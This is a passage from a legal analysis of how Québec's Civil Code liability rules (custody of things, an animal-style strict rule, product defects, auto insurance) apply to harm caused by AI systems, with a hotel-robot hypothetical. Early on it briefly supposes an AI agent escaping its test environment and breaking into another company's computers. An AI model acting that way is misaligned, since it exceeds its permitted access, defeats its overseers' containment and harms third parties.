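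Vermeys gives Hal as an example of a plagiarising algorithm. Scott French created the program in the early 1990s to write in the style of the novelist Jacqueline Susann. Vermeys concedes that this was not plagiarism in the strict sense. It is not a good example of an autonomous act either, because French built the program to produce the imitation. A better example would be a text generator that copied a living author's paragraph into an answer when the user had asked only for background on a subject. The program would have selected and reproduced the passage without anyone asking for it.

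Software could also do damage without publishing anything, for example if an AI agent escaped its test environment and broke into another company's computers. On the wider reading of dynamism, the agent would have played an active role in that damage too.

### Support without a precedent

No author seems to have endorsed article 1465 as a complete answer to harm caused by AI. Vermeys himself concludes that the existing rules are sometimes ill-suited to autonomous agents. Lacroix accepts that a user with custody of a robot could be liable under the article, but she prefers a compensation fund. Fasken's lawyers say only that it is "possible" the article applies to software alone, although the firm's *Self-driving vehicles* (2026) includes the article in its account of the law on those vehicles.

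No Québec judgment applying the article to an AI system had surfaced by December 2026 either, though small-claims awards like the one about the Chicoutimi manhole cover are easy to miss. Gowling WLG's *Specter Aviation Limited v. Laprade* (2025) describes the province's first judicial sanction related to the use of AI, but punishing someone for how they used AI differs from compensating a person harmed by an AI system. Fasken expects judges to keep adapting the existing Code to claims for harm caused by AI until Québec's legislature enacts more specific rules.

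## The case that the article fits AI badly, and the proposed replacements

Even if an AI system is a thing that can act by itself, a victim can recover under article 1465 only if someone had custody of the system and cannot prove reasonable care. Vermeys sees a problem with each condition.

### Custody of a system nobody fully controls

Courts usually treat the person using a thing as its custodian. Vermeys relies on a demanding version of the custody test from the French jurist Jean Carbonnier, who wrote that a custodian must be able to master every element of the thing, perhaps including its "secrets internes" (internal secrets), because he cannot otherwise prevent the damage. Users of AI systems rarely have that mastery, because the code is often a trade secret and a system that keeps learning may start to behave in ways that neither its programmers nor its users planned.

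Vermeys then considers whether, by analogy with electricity, the programmer could be the custodian, and finds the same difficulty. As a deep-learning system takes in new data, it moves away from its original programming, and the programmer no longer knows or controls the calculations behind its decisions. If neither the user nor the programmer has custody, the victim may have nobody to sue under article 1465.

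Québec judges have not usually demanded this much mastery. In *Doucet*, the company's superintendent could not explain why the furnace had exploded, yet two judges were willing to presume that the company was at fault. The trial judge in the Lorette River case regarded Québec City as the river's custodian. The city could not control the rain, but it could restrict building on the flood plain and enlarge its sewers. These cases suggest that control means being able to take precautions. Carbonnier's own reason supports this reading, because a person who does not understand how a machine works can often still prevent damage by switching it off.

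Fasken's *Self-Driving Vehicles and Civil Liability* applies the custody test to cars. If a driver turned on the driving system as the manufacturer instructed, and it was operating in the conditions it was designed for, he could argue that he had no effective control when the accident happened. Fasken's lawyers doubt that this would be enough, because he chose to activate the system, used it and maintained it. They expect the answer to depend on the level of automation. An owner is more likely to be the custodian of a car that controls only its speed or its steering (Level 1) than of one that never needs a human driver (Level 5).

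A fully autonomous (Level 5) car can still have a custodian. A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses only the destination, while the company running the fleet decides where the cars operate, maintains them and can take them off the road. The company is therefore a much more natural custodian than the passenger.

Custody is harder to assign when software has no physical form. Fasken expects courts to compare how much supervision and control each person had. Lavery's *Smart product liability* (2023) distinguishes "frontend" custody, held by the person who controls the product in use, from "backend" custody, held by whoever controls the algorithm. This would give the victim two possible defendants. But Lavery adds that either custodian could be liable if its own fault contributed to the harm. If the victim had to prove that fault, they would lose the main advantage of article 1465.

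### Is it too easy to prove care?

Vermeys's second objection assumes that the user is the custodian. The user must then prove that he was not at fault, which Vermeys thinks would be relatively easy because nobody can expect a reasonably careful person to master the complexity of a neural network.

That is true of the network, but a court can judge what the custodian did with the system, including whether he chose one suited to the job, followed the instructions, installed updates and kept using it after it had started to go wrong. The tenant whose sprinklers leaked lost because he had no watchman and no alarm, not because he misunderstood plumbing. Fasken cites the rules of a Québec pilot project for autonomous buses, which required the driver to stay attentive and be ready to take over at any time. The firm infers that users who fail to monitor a system properly will generally not escape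 their obligations by blaming a malfunction.

Courts will also need a standard of care. Fasken suggests they may borrow one from governments, industry bodies or the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of ethical principles that more than 200 organisations had signed by 2023. If a company signed the Declaration and then ignored it, a court could count that against the company.

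Vermeys's objection is therefore strongest when the custodian is a careful private user. Someone who buys a household robot, follows the manual and has no warning of trouble will probably be able to prove reasonable care, and the victim will then get nothing from him. A business that runs many such machines must do more to show reasonable care, since it can test them and keep records of incidents. The article also fits badly because the user often has the clearest custody, while the developer, who could do most to prevent a hidden error, may not be a custodian at all.

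### What car insurance leaves to the Code

Self-driving cars are a useful test of custody, but article 1465 has little application to them because the public insurance scheme that bars lawsuits over car injuries covers them too. Fasken explains that the insurer, the SAAQ, pays regardless of what caused the accident, even if it was a software failure or a cyberattack. The Code therefore matters mainly for property damage, such as a crushed bicycle.

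Even for property damage, the insurance statute (Québec Official Publisher, *Automobile Insurance*) takes priority over the ordinary rules of the Code. It makes a car's owner, along with the driver, liable for property damage the car causes. The owner can escape liability by proving that the victim or a third person was at fault, or that superior force caused the damage. But the owner cannot plead superior force that results from "the condition or the running order of the automobile". There are narrow exceptions for stolen cars and some cars left with a garage.

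Canadian Lawyer describes this as a "strict liability type regime". An owner whose driving software failed could not escape liability by proving that he had looked after the car, although that would be a complete defence under article 1465. He could try to blame the manufacturer as a third person, but he would have to prove its fault. The provisions, which date from 1977, would give the victim of a software failure more protection than article 1465 does.

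When two vehicles collide, each owner normally claims from their own insurer, and the insurers divide responsibility using a chart of common accidents. An insurer that has paid can sue the manufacturer or software developer under the ordinary rules. Fasken thinks these claims will be the difficult ones, because the insurer will need expert evidence, and probably the car's data, to show what failed.

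This has had little practical effect so far. Fasken reports that, according to the SAAQ, no autonomous vehicles are on sale or in operation in Québec. Level 4 and 5 vehicles may operate only in authorised pilot projects, and the transport minister can require the manufacturer or distributor in such a project to reimburse the SAAQ for injuries. Fasken describes this as the province's only explicit legislative response to the shift of risk from drivers to manufacturers.

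### A rule modelled on animals

For AI, Vermeys considers replacing article 1465 with a rule copied from article 1466. That article makes the owner of an animal strictly liable for injury it causes, even if the animal was in someone else's custody or had escaped. Anyone using the animal at the time is liable together with the owner. Éducaloi, a legal information service, tells dog owners that they are responsible for a bite even if they had no control over the dog when it happened.

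Vermeys would change "animal" to "algorithm", which would make the algorithm's owner liable. Amazon would therefore be liable for harm caused by Alexa, even though the customer owns the speaker. He thinks this makes sense because Amazon is best placed to limit the risk. The victim would not have to work out who had custody, and the developer could not avoid liability by proving it had taken care.

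Ownership is also difficult to apply to open-source software, because anyone may use and modify it, and the original author may have no idea who is running it. For this case, Vermeys cites Nathalie Nevejans, who wrote a study of robot law for the European Parliament. She would generally hold liable the person who developed the application that enabled the robot to cause the damage. Her approach brings back some of the uncertainty, because the court would have to trace the harm to one developer's work.

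Lacroix rejects the comparison with animals because the Code recognises them as sentient beings with biological needs, and robots are neither sentient nor alive. This is a good reason not to give robots the status of animals, but a weak reason not to copy the liability rule. A legislature can make the owner of an algorithm strictly liable without believing that algorithms resemble animals. Lacroix also thinks liability without fault, combined with insurance, could be a suitable way to compensate victims.

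Vermeys also writes that article 1465 would probably lead to a result similar to that of the animal rule. This is hard to reconcile with his second objection. If a user can easily prove reasonable care, the victim often loses under article 1465, but the same proof makes no difference under the animal rule. The two rules give the same result only when the custodian cannot prove care.

He may have meant only that both rules would identify the same defendant, since he then says that replacing custody with ownership would clarify matters. But this reading conflicts with his first objection, in which he doubts that the programmer has custody. His objection about proof of care is the more persuasive of his two positions, and it makes the choice between the rules important.

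### Claims against the maker

The Code already allows a victim to sue the companies that made or sold the machine. Article 1468 makes the manufacturer, distributor and supplier of a movable thing liable for injury that a safety defect causes to a third person. Under article 1469, a thing has a safety defect if it does not offer the safety people are normally entitled to expect. The cause may be bad design or manufacture, poor preservation or presentation, or insufficient warnings about the dangers and how to avoid them.

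The victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It also seems that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by blaming a company that supplied the AI. Lavery cites *Venmar Ventilation*, in which the Court of Appeal held the maker of an air exchanger liable even though the defect was in a subcontractor's motor.

But the victim must prove the defect and that it caused the harm. Fasken expects courts may be reluctant to find a safety defect in an AI system without expert evidence. It can also be unclear what counts as a defect. Vermeys argues that the chatbot Tay had a safety defect, even though its algorithm worked perfectly, because its programmers had left it open to manipulation by users.

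Article 1473 gives the maker two defences. The first applies if the victim was aware of the defect, or was in a position to discover it or to predict the harm. To use the second, the maker must prove that nobody could have known of the defect, given the state of knowledge when it made, distributed or supplied the thing. The maker must also have met its duty to inform people once it learned of the defect. Vermeys worried in 2018 that the second defence would be a serious obstacle for victims because deep learning was so new.

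Fasken is more sceptical of such pleas. The firm says that manufacturers and specialised sellers have very rarely succeeded by claiming ignorance under the related warranty against hidden defects. It finds the exception for unknowable risks plausible for AI, but expects courts to look first at how the developer tested the system before and after release.

The success of the defence depends largely on how a court describes the defect. A developer can hardly say that nobody knew learning systems make unexpected mistakes, even though it may have been unable to predict a particular one. The defence will therefore usually fail if the defect is a lack of safeguards against such mistakes, but the developer has a better chance if it is an obscure flaw in what the system learned.

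### Making the robot itself liable

Some authors would give AI systems legal personality, so that victims could sue the system itself. Because a robot has no money, each proposal also has to provide money to compensate victims. In one scheme that Vermeys describes, developers would submit an AI agent for certification and pay a premium that rises with the agent's intelligence. Websites would refuse to deal with uncertified agents, which would push developers to get theirs certified.

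Vermeys accepts that such a scheme could work, but sees no good reason to make the agent a legal person. He agrees with Nevejans that the idea is "aussi inutile qu'incongrue" (as useless as it is incongruous). The compensation would come entirely from the insurance, and an insurer can cover damage done by a machine without treating it as a person, as car insurers already do.

Lacroix's idea that a robot might be liable under the Québec Charter without being at fault starts from *de Montigny v. Brossard* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court of Canada said that an unlawful act under article 49 is *often* the same as a civil fault. She took "often" to allow for unlawful acts that are not civil faults. On her reading, an act is unlawful if it breaks a rule protecting someone else's legitimate interest, whatever the state of mind behind it.

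The argument then becomes circular. The Charter applies only between persons, so a robot would already have to be a person to owe compensation under it.

Lacroix prefers to take compensation out of liability law. The owner or user would register and insure the robot, and a state fund would help guarantee payment. Victims would not have to find out who was at fault. She notes that this would add paperwork and make robots more expensive to own, which might slow their spread. A fund also weakens the incentive to be careful unless premiums reflect risk or the fund can recover its money from whoever caused the harm.

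### A hypothetical case: the hotel's cleaning robot

Suppose a photographer goes to a hotel to meet a guest and has no contract with the hotel. She puts an open case of cameras on the lobby floor, and the hotel's cleaning robot soaks it, destroying $6,000 of equipment. The hotel owns and maintains the robot. Another company built it, using navigation software that a third company owns. Nobody was guiding the robot, and nobody can explain why it failed to avoid the case.

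| Rule | What the photographer must prove | Main defence | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1457 | A fault by the hotel that caused the damage | The hotel was not at fault | The photographer |
| Article 1465 | The robot's autonomous act caused the damage, and the hotel had custody | The hotel took reasonable care | The hotel, unless it has good evidence of care |
| Article 1468 | A safety defect in the robot caused the damage | Nobody could have known of the defect | The manufacturer if she can prove the defect; otherwise the photographer |
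| Animal-type rule | The robot's algorithm caused the damage, and the defendant owned or was using it | Superior force; care is no defence | The software company or the hotel |

Article 1457 is difficult for the photographer to use because she knows nothing about how the hotel ran the robot. She could win if staff had ignored earlier accidents, but she would have to find that out and prove it.

Under article 1465, the hotel would have to prove that it was not at fault. Custody should be easy to establish, because the hotel decided where and when the robot worked and could switch it off. The hotel would need to show, for example, that the robot was suitable for a busy lobby, that staff had maintained it and that someone could stop it. A manager's testimony that nobody understands neural networks would not be enough. With good records the hotel would probably win, and the photographer would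 bear the loss. If the evidence about the hotel's care were evenly balanced, the hotel would have to pay.

A claim against the manufacturer under article 1468 looks good in principle. People leave bags on lobby floors every day, so a cleaning robot that soaks them arguably does not offer the safety people expect. The manufacturer could hardly argue that it couldn't have known of the danger. But an expert's report could cost a large part of the $6,000, so this claim is better suited to an insurer or a group of victims.

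Under the animal-type rule, she would win even if everyone had been careful. The software company would be liable as owner of the algorithm. If the legislature copied article 1466 exactly, the hotel would also be liable just for using the algorithm. Vermeys seems to favour a less strict rule for users, since his example of a user who shares liability is someone who misuses an Amazon speaker.

A hotel that paid the photographer might still recover from the seller. A professional seller warrants that its goods have no hidden defects, and the law presumes a defect if they malfunction or deteriorate too soon compared with similar goods. Robinson Sheppard Shapiro's *The Excavator Lost Its Mind, But The Court Of Appeal Did Not!* (2025) describes a December 2024 judgment about a fire whose cause nobody could determine. The Court of Appeal held the seller liable because the seller had not proved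 misuse or superior force.

The hotel would first have to show that the robot malfunctioned, which Fasken expects to require detailed expert evidence when the product is a complex AI system. The contract of sale might also limit the seller's liability, although a professional seller cannot exclude liability for defects it knew about or could not have been unaware of. Even so, the hotel has the robot, its records and a contract with the seller, so it is much better placed than the photographer to pursue the companies that made and sold the machine.
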